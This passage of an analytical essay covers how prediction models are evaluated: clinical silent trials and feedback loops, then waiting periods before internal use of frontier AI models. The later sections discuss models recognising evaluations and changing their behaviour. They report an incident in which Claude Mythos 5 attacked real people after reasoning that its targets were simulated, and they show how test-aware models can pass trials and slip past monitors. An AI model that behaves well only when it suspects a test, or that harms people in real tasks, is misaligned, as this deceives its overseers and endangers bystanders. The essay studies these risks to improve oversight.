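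Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if the error measure is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond only weakly to changes in the model. Without those conditions, retraining may never settle. Whether retraining settles does not show whether the borrowers are better off.

### A harmful model that looks more accurate

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital uses a model that predicts who will be alive in six months based on how fast their tumour grows, and it treats only the patients with good prospects. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner but respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops giving radiotherapy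 to the patients who benefit most from it.

Suppose the hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When it treats everyone, 70 of the first group and 50 of the second survive. The model correctly predicts survival rates of 70 and 50 percent, and its AUROC is 0.60. Doctors then stop treating fast-growing tumours because the model predicts poor survival, and only 30 of those patients survive. Twenty more people die, but the AUROC rises to 0.70 because the gap in survival rates between the groups has doubled, which makes patients easier to rank. A silent trial could not have revealed this harm, since the hospital would still have been treating everyone.

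Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model *self-fulfilling* if its AUROC stays the same or rises once doctors act on it, and *harmful* if some group of patients then does worse. They prove that a model can be both, under three conditions:

- Before the model, the hospital treated either everyone or no one.
- With the model, it treats only one of two groups, which differ in a single yes-or-no feature.
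- The mix of patients stays the same.

If the treatment helps both groups and the hospital used to treat everyone, restricting it to the patients with better prospects is always harmful and self-fulfilling, however accurate the model was on old data. In the researchers' simulations, the AUROC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1.

A falling AUROC can equally be good news. If doctors give an effective drug to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, those patients have fewer heart attacks and the model ranks people less well. A hospital that withdrew the model for this reason would harm them. The meaning of a change in AUROC depends on whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now:

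| Treated before the model | Treated with the model | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients with good prospects | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Patients with good prospects | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | High-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | High-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer these rules for checking a model that a hospital has already deployed without a proper trial, and advise against using them to decide whether to deploy a new one. The rules don't cover the many hospitals that already treat some patients and not others.

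Another common check is *calibration*. A model is well calibrated if its predicted percentages match the actual rates, so that half of the patients it gives a 50 percent chance of survival do survive. In the invented hospital, the model still predicts 50 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 30 percent survive after radiotherapy is withdrawn. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that was well calibrated on old data remains so only if, in each group, the treatment has not changed or has no effect on the outcome.

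They conclude that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. That is right for the predicted outcome, but the model could still be useful if it spared patients a treatment that had side effects and didn't help them.

Poor calibration after deployment is therefore a sign that something has changed, for better or worse. Retraining, the usual response, removes that sign. The retrained model predicts 30 percent survival for fast-growing tumours, doctors continue to withhold treatment, and 30 percent survive. The model is now performatively stable, but the hospital's new records contain no treated patients with fast-growing tumours, so off-policy evaluation on those records cannot show what the treatment would have done.

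*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a similar example with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose hospitals use a model to advise against ECMO for patients with less than a 10 percent chance of survival, and this excludes people who have had a stem-cell transplant. Their survival may get worse because they no longer receive ECMO. If the technology later improves enough to save them, doctors won't notice because they aren't trying it on these patients.

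### A silent trial that changed a clinician's practice

Predictions can influence events even during a silent trial. Mandy Rickard, a nurse practitioner at the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto, ran the clinic for children with swollen kidneys and oversaw the hospital's kidney model. During the model's silent phase, she found that she could anticipate how it would classify an ultrasound image. SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care* reports that the share of these children she sent for invasive nuclear scans fell from 80 to 58 percent over three years.

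The hospital's researchers call this "induced belief revision". They distinguish what a clinician learns by collecting and labelling the data from what she learns by repeatedly seeing the model's inputs and outputs. Either can change how she treats patients when the model is not running.

This is an observation of one person, and the hospital's account mentions no comparison group. The hospital attributes the fall in scans to the model and says Rickard made no other changes to her practice. But three more years of experience, or labelling images without ever seeing a prediction, could also have made her more selective. The account gives no figures for undetected blocked kidneys, so the fall in scans does not by itself show that care improved.

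A leak like this could have done harm, because the version of the model in Kwong and colleagues' first silent test did no better than chance. A clinician who had learned to judge images as it did might have sent the wrong children for scans. A leak also damages the evidence from the trial. If clinicians scan fewer of the children whom the model classifies as healthy, they may find some blockages late or not at all, and the trial may count the model's wrong predictions about those children as correct.

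Setting λ to zero in the software therefore does not guarantee that a model has no influence. The operator must also hide its outputs from everyone who makes decisions about the cases, including people who help to run the trial. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, a model at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions over six months, and the hospital stored the predictions where clinicians could not see them. Hiding outputs is harder in a small specialist clinic, where the person best able to check them may also treat most of the patients. The Toronto team advises particular care there.

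### Whether people follow the advice

A silent trial hides the model's outputs, so it can't measure how people will respond to them. People may trust a model too much or too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight.

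*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared live and silent use of AI Consult at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. AI Consult uses a language model to check a clinician's notes during a visit. It shows green if it finds no problem and yellow for advice that the clinician may open or ignore. A red alert interrupts the visit until the clinician acknowledges it, but the clinician doesn't have to change the decision.

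From 30 January to 18 April 2025, a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic saw these alerts. For the other half, the tool ran in shadow mode and logged the alerts they would have seen. The researchers could therefore count how many visits in each group ended with a red alert unresolved.

At first the share was 35 to 40 percent in both groups, so showing people the alerts had made little difference. Penda found the alerts mostly sound. It made the tool faster, removed some unhelpful alerts, coached the clinicians using it and told them how they compared with their colleagues. The share then fell to 20 percent in the live group and stayed at 40 percent in the shadow group.

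Doctors who did not know which group a visit belonged to reviewed a sample of the records. In the first month, the live group made 4 percent fewer treatment errors than the shadow group, a difference that could be due to chance. Over the next seven weeks, it made 13 percent fewer. No one could have predicted this change from the shadow logs, because it came largely from how clinicians used the tool. The study can't separate the effect of the coaching from that of the technical improvements, because Penda introduced both within a short period.

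The clinicians also learned from the tool, as Rickard may have done. The share of visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45 to 35 percent in the live group but stayed between 45 and 50 percent in the shadow group. This is stronger evidence than the Toronto case because it includes a comparison group. The difference between the groups also suggests that little of the learning spread to colleagues in the same clinics who could not see the alerts.

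OpenAI, whose model the tool used, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The reviewers judged written records, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of the live group's patients and 4.3 percent of the others reported not feeling better after eight days, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Measuring outcomes with a comparison group

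A later trial of the same tool was designed to measure patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it between April and July 2025. Experts judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days for the 9,691 patients. ReachMD reports a failure rate of 2.2 percent with the tool and 2.0 percent without it, although notes and treatment plans were better with the tool.

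If the two groups were about the same size, chance alone could shift the difference by roughly 0.6 percentage points in either direction, so the trial does not rule out a modest benefit or harm. Many patients in primary care also recover whether or not their clinician makes a mistake. The tool would probably have passed a gate based on clinicians' errors, but it would have failed one that required better outcomes for patients.

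Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend this kind of trial, in which only some clinicians have access to the model. Assigning clinicians instead of patients helps keep the model from influencing the comparison group's care, because a doctor who sees predictions for half of her patients may learn to anticipate them for the rest. But one clinician's patients tend to have similar results, so the trial needs more patients to reach the same precision.

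Comparing outcomes before and after a launch is simpler but less reliable. At the Zurich hospital where McMahon and colleagues tested reminder calls, the share of missed MRI appointments had already varied between 12 and 22 percent in the years before the calls. They therefore compared the patients they called with similar patients from the same months. Overall, the called group did no better than the control group, even though patients who answered the phone missed 18.4 percent of appointments and those who didn't answer missed 26.7 percent. People who answer the phone may be more reliable anyway, so researchers should compare whole groups as assigned.

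Knowing that an AI is present can itself change how people work. *Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection* warns that radiologists may try to outperform the model or rely on it too heavily. In the planned trial, the control group gets a sham model, so neither group knows whether it has the real one.

Repeating a trial for every update would be expensive. *Just Trial Once* sets out conditions under which data from one randomised trial can be used to estimate, or at least put limits on, the effect of a later version of the model. The trial data may provide little information about patients for whom the new version would give a prediction that no similar patient received in the trial.

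Keeping a small random group of clinicians in shadow mode after a model is promoted can help explain a decline in its accuracy, as a control group does in a canary release. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in routine hospital use, none of which kept the performance it had shown in testing. The declines were more closely associated with changes in how the hospital recorded and delivered data than with changes in the patients. The study could not show whether the predictions themselves had contributed.

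An operator could investigate this with a held-out group. If accuracy falls in both groups, the patients or the data have probably changed. If accuracy changes only where clinicians see the predictions, the cause is probably how they respond to them, and comparing patients' outcomes shows whether that response is helping. In the invented cancer hospital, 50 percent of the held-out patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, compared with 30 percent of those whose clinicians see the predictions. With about 90 such patients in each group, the hospital would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

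Patients whose clinicians are in the held-out group go without a tool that may help them, so an operator might want to rotate clinicians through that group. But clinicians who have used the model for months may have learned to anticipate its predictions, and would bring that knowledge into the held-out group.

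## Waiting periods for frontier models, and models that recognise a trial

A hospital can withhold a model's predictions from some of its clinicians and compare them with the clinicians who see the predictions. An AI developer cannot make that kind of comparison once its staff use a new model to help build the next one, because there is only one successor and the new model has already influenced it. Several recent proposals would therefore require a waiting period before a new model is used for certain work inside the company.

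A whole model usually goes through probation in stages. A small group tests it, then employees use it widely, then perhaps some outside partners, and finally the public. As in a canary release, each stage has more users than the last. But the number of users is a poor measure of a model's influence, because a model that a few hundred engineers use to write training code may affect the future more than one that millions of people use to plan meals.

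### Influence inside the company

According to *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, developers use unreleased models to write security-critical code and to analyse the results of safety tests. A model that analyses those results has some influence over the gate, since a mistake could help a faulty successor pass.

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argues that tests shortly before release come too late for some dangers. Before release, thieves could steal the model, employees could misuse it, and a model with unintended goals could sabotage research. METR recommends testing for dangerous abilities before wide internal use at the latest. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that a misaligned model might corrupt its successor, and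 that testing the finished model shortly before release would be too late to prevent this. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, similarly describes risks as now emerging earlier, during development.

Internal influence is also hard to roll back. Suppose that in January a model writes a program to select training data, in February the company trains a successor on that data, and in April staff find a fault in the program. Withdrawing the first model would leave the fault's effects in the second. The company would have to retrain the successor, and would need records of everything the first model worked on. Agents that write their own skills have the same problem when they copy a bad skill into new ones.

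### What each proposal blocks

Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a fixed wait for each *checkpoint*, a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training:

1. The developer computes a hash, a short code that depends on the exact weights, and files it with an auditor.
2. For X days, the developer may use the checkpoint only for safety testing. X would start at 10 and might rise to 90.
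3. After that, employees may use the checkpoint for other work.

Changing the weights changes the hash, so the auditor can check that the model in use is the one the company filed. A corrected version has a new hash, so it has to wait again. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, for instance if a patched model could counter a harmful one that is already doing damage.

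*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a longer wait that restricts fewer uses of a model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human understanding. A model with significantly greater capabilities could not help improve future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend this period substantially. The rule would still let the company use the model for other work or sell it during that time. Anthropic has said it will try a 14-day version on itself.

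The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, has suggested a lag under which only models trained at least nine months ago could carry out or assist AI research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) allows another definition, in which a newer model may do research if it is no more capable than the models of X months ago. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public* (2026), would replace the fixed period with a rule that a company could use a model for internal research only after releasing it to the public.

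| Proposal | Length of wait | What the model may not do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Wang | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | Any internal work except safety testing |
| Amodei | 60 to 90 days at first | Help to improve future frontier models |
| Anthropic's own trial | 14 days | Research aimed at improving future models |
| AI Futures Project | 9 months | Carry out or assist AI research |
| Brinton | Until public release | Internal research |

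Wang's waiting period gives testers time, while Amodei's mainly limits how fast developers can move. Each period is fixed and ends on schedule whatever the tests find, so neither is a gate in the sense used so far. Wang mentions the alternative of waiting until the developer meets some condition. Amodei separately proposes giving the government the power to block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable, which could provide the missing gate.

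### Delaying only the public release

*Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), a personal and tentative piece by a writer at the AI Futures Project, warns against holding a model back from the public while the company goes on using it. It argues that the goals of a future AI capable of seizing power would depend largely on the earlier model that did the research to build it, and that model works inside the company. By the time anyone tests the more dangerous AI for release, it may be able to appear safe or to win the argument about releasing it.

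A long delay also leaves outsiders with an outdated idea of what AI can do, and concentrates the strongest models in a few hands. Anthropic began using the first version of Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released it to the public four months later. The essay tentatively calls this delay a mistake, on the grounds that Mythos did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe.

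The essay accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, such as help with biological weapons, but finds the effect over one to five years unclear. It also identifies a serious drawback of early release, that rival developers can use the public model to speed up their own research. For models that can automate most AI research, it favours releasing them publicly before using them for that research. This reverses the usual order. It makes sense if internal research is the most consequential use of a model, but it depends on the public release being safe enough to serve as the trial.

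### How long testers get now

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists how long outside testers had with various models before release. Its compiler gathered the figures with an AI model's help and spot-checked them. The list may not be representative, because many developers publish no figures.

| Model | Tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
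| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. That is four weeks, which is longer than any period in the table, twice Anthropic's 14 days, and well above Wang's starting value of 10 days.

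Extra time matters for finding faults that develop slowly, and for tests that people have to design after seeing what the model does. It matters less for short tests, since a developer with enough computers can run a million of them in an afternoon. Wang expects X to rise because stronger models may have problems that appear only in long tasks, in large groups of agents or after the model has built up a memory.

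### Objections and replies

The obvious drawback is that a company cannot fully use a model it has paid to train. Wang's design reduces this problem by letting training continue and waits overlap. If the waiting period X is ten days and the company files a checkpoint every two days, another checkpoint clears every two days after the first ten. Staff then always have a model to work with, but it is at least ten days old. Wang decided against blocking training of the next checkpoint during the wait, partly because that would lead developers to save fewer checkpoints for testing.

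A waiting period also needs a definition of a new model. If a rule compared each checkpoint only with the one before, a developer could make large progress in steps too small to count. Wang instead compares each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait. Small gains then add up until the whole model family falls under the rule, much as a start anchor catches a series of small losses. It is still difficult to decide how much better a model must be to count as "substantially more capable". Wang would penalise a developer that wrongly claimed exemption, but has not settled the penalty. Wang would also exempt models below a minimum level of ability.

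Somebody also has to check that companies observe the waiting period. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every computing job, including which model ran and who used it, for an outside auditor to inspect. They mainly want to cap the share of computing power that goes into making models more capable, but they suggest that the same logs could verify a waiting period. They think strong auditing could keep the error in reported shares to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. That may be accurate enough for a cap, but it's less reassuring for a waiting period, because a model doing a few percent of a company's research could still influence its successor.

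Rivals are a harder problem, because a company that waits alone may fall behind one that does not, and a national law does not bind foreign developers. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises Amodei's reply to the same concern about milder measures, which is that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, agrees that a waiting period is worth having but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

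Other critics object that the waits are too short to matter, because research continues with the best model already cleared, which is only slightly behind. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Lifland estimates that 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both analyses use the same group's model, so neither confirms the other, and Lifland stresses the wide uncertainty. Lifland's estimate assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A rule that covered only large improvements would presumably delay progress less.

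Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate and supposes, for the sake of argument, that rapid self-improvement takes six more generations of Claude. Waiting 14 days for each would add up to 84 days. These criticisms are strong objections to a short wait meant to slow development, but weaker objections to one meant for testing, because even ten days of tests before internal use could catch a fault that would otherwise reach the next model, provided that a bad model would fail those tests.

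### Suspecting a test, and acting on the suspicion

Evaluation awareness has become common in frontier models. UK AISI reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

That figure measures how often the model suspected a test. To behave well only under test, a model must also be able to tell tests from real work and act on the difference. If it suspected a test in 96 percent of real tasks too, its suspicion would be little help in telling them apart. And if it suspected a test but behaved as usual, the trial would still give accurate evidence of its usual behaviour.

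Anthropic's measurement comes closer to answering the second question. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the report Anthropic published with Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity studied each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

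The 96 percent and 43 percent figures come from different tests and different methods, so they can't be read together as how often the model suspects a test and how often it changes its behaviour. The 43 percent also excludes any transcript in which the model suspected a test but the judge found no link to a choice. cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. The affected choice might be a refusal to do something harmful, or a shortcut that the model considered acceptable because nothing was real.

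A model's suspicion that it is being tested can make its behaviour worse as well as better. In July 2026, during a UK AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

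### What a pass is worth

Suppose 10 percent of candidate models are bad, and 90 percent of the bad ones behave well on trial because they recognise it. Suppose also that every good candidate passes. Then

chance that a candidate is bad, given a pass = (0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 9.1 percent

Out of 1,000 candidates, 990 pass, including 90 bad ones. Passing the trial therefore lowers the chance that a model is bad by less than one percentage point. If only 20 percent of bad candidates passed, a pass would lower that chance to about 2.2 percent.

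Repeating the trial helps only if each repetition has a new chance of catching a bad model. With ten independent trials, the chance that a model which passed them all is bad would fall to about 3.7 percent. But if the same 90 bad models recognise the test every time, the chance stays at 9.1 percent however many trials are run. Extending a wait from 10 days to 90 would then add little, unless the testers used the time to try something different.

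Failures are still informative. Suppose good candidates accidentally fail 1 percent of the time. Out of the same 1,000 candidates, 10 bad ones and 9 good ones fail, so a failure raises the chance that a candidate is bad from 10 percent to more than half. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

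The same arithmetic can make improving results hard to interpret. Suppose 10 percent of an older generation of models were bad and half of those failed, giving a failure rate of 5 percent. If the rate falls to 1 percent for a newer generation, it could be that only 2 percent are now bad and half of those still fail, or that 10 percent are still bad but only a tenth of those fail. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

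### Evidence that still helps

A more realistic trial is harder for a bad model to recognise. For example, GPT-5.2 classified only about 5 percent of OpenAI's replayed conversations as tests. Trials of agents also need realistic tools and data, because inconsistencies can reveal the test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

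The most realistic way to test a model is to give it real work. In a short post on the forum LessWrong, Joey KL suggests making gradual deployment a formal part of the safety evidence, because developers will struggle to build tests that increasingly intelligent models can't recognise. Developers already release models internally, and sometimes to early customers, but Joey KL sees little sign that they use the results systematically. Because real work gives the candidate real influence, its first tasks should be ones where a mistake does little damage, which rules out building its successor. But a model can behave well on such tasks and still behave badly when more is at stake.

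Measurements of a model's internal activity may help because they do not rely on its behaviour alone. Suppose such a measurement flags 70 percent of the 90 bad models that passed the trial in the earlier example, and 5 percent of the 900 good ones. Removing the flagged models would eliminate 63 bad models and 45 good ones, and the chance that a remaining model is bad would fall from 9.1 to about 3.1 percent. To check the 70 percent figure, researchers would have to test the measurement on models they already know to be bad, and those may differ from bad models that arise by accident.

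A developer can also measure directly how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. It could give the model pairs of tasks that differ only in how much they look like a test, and compare how often it misbehaves in each version. A small difference would make ordinary test results more credible, although the model might still behave differently in situations the pairs don't cover.

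After promotion, monitoring can catch some of what the trial missed. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitors that detect mistakes or unauthorised actions and trigger automatic safeguards or human review. AIAIAI.FYI reports that OpenAI monitors models during training and internal use, and uses auditing agents to search for misbehaviour. OpenAI has found that judging each action separately is not enough for models that work for hours or days, because an action's purpose may be clear only from the whole run. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to work within companies with the same access as employees, partly so they can check whether the monitors cover every use of a model.

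Monitoring happens after the candidate has gained influence, so it limits harm only if someone acts before the harm is done or has passed into the next model. It may also be getting less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) used UK AISI's tests of unreleased models to track the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor. Many are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. A developer that relies on monitoring to make up for a weak trial would therefore need to retest the monitor on each new model before promoting that model.
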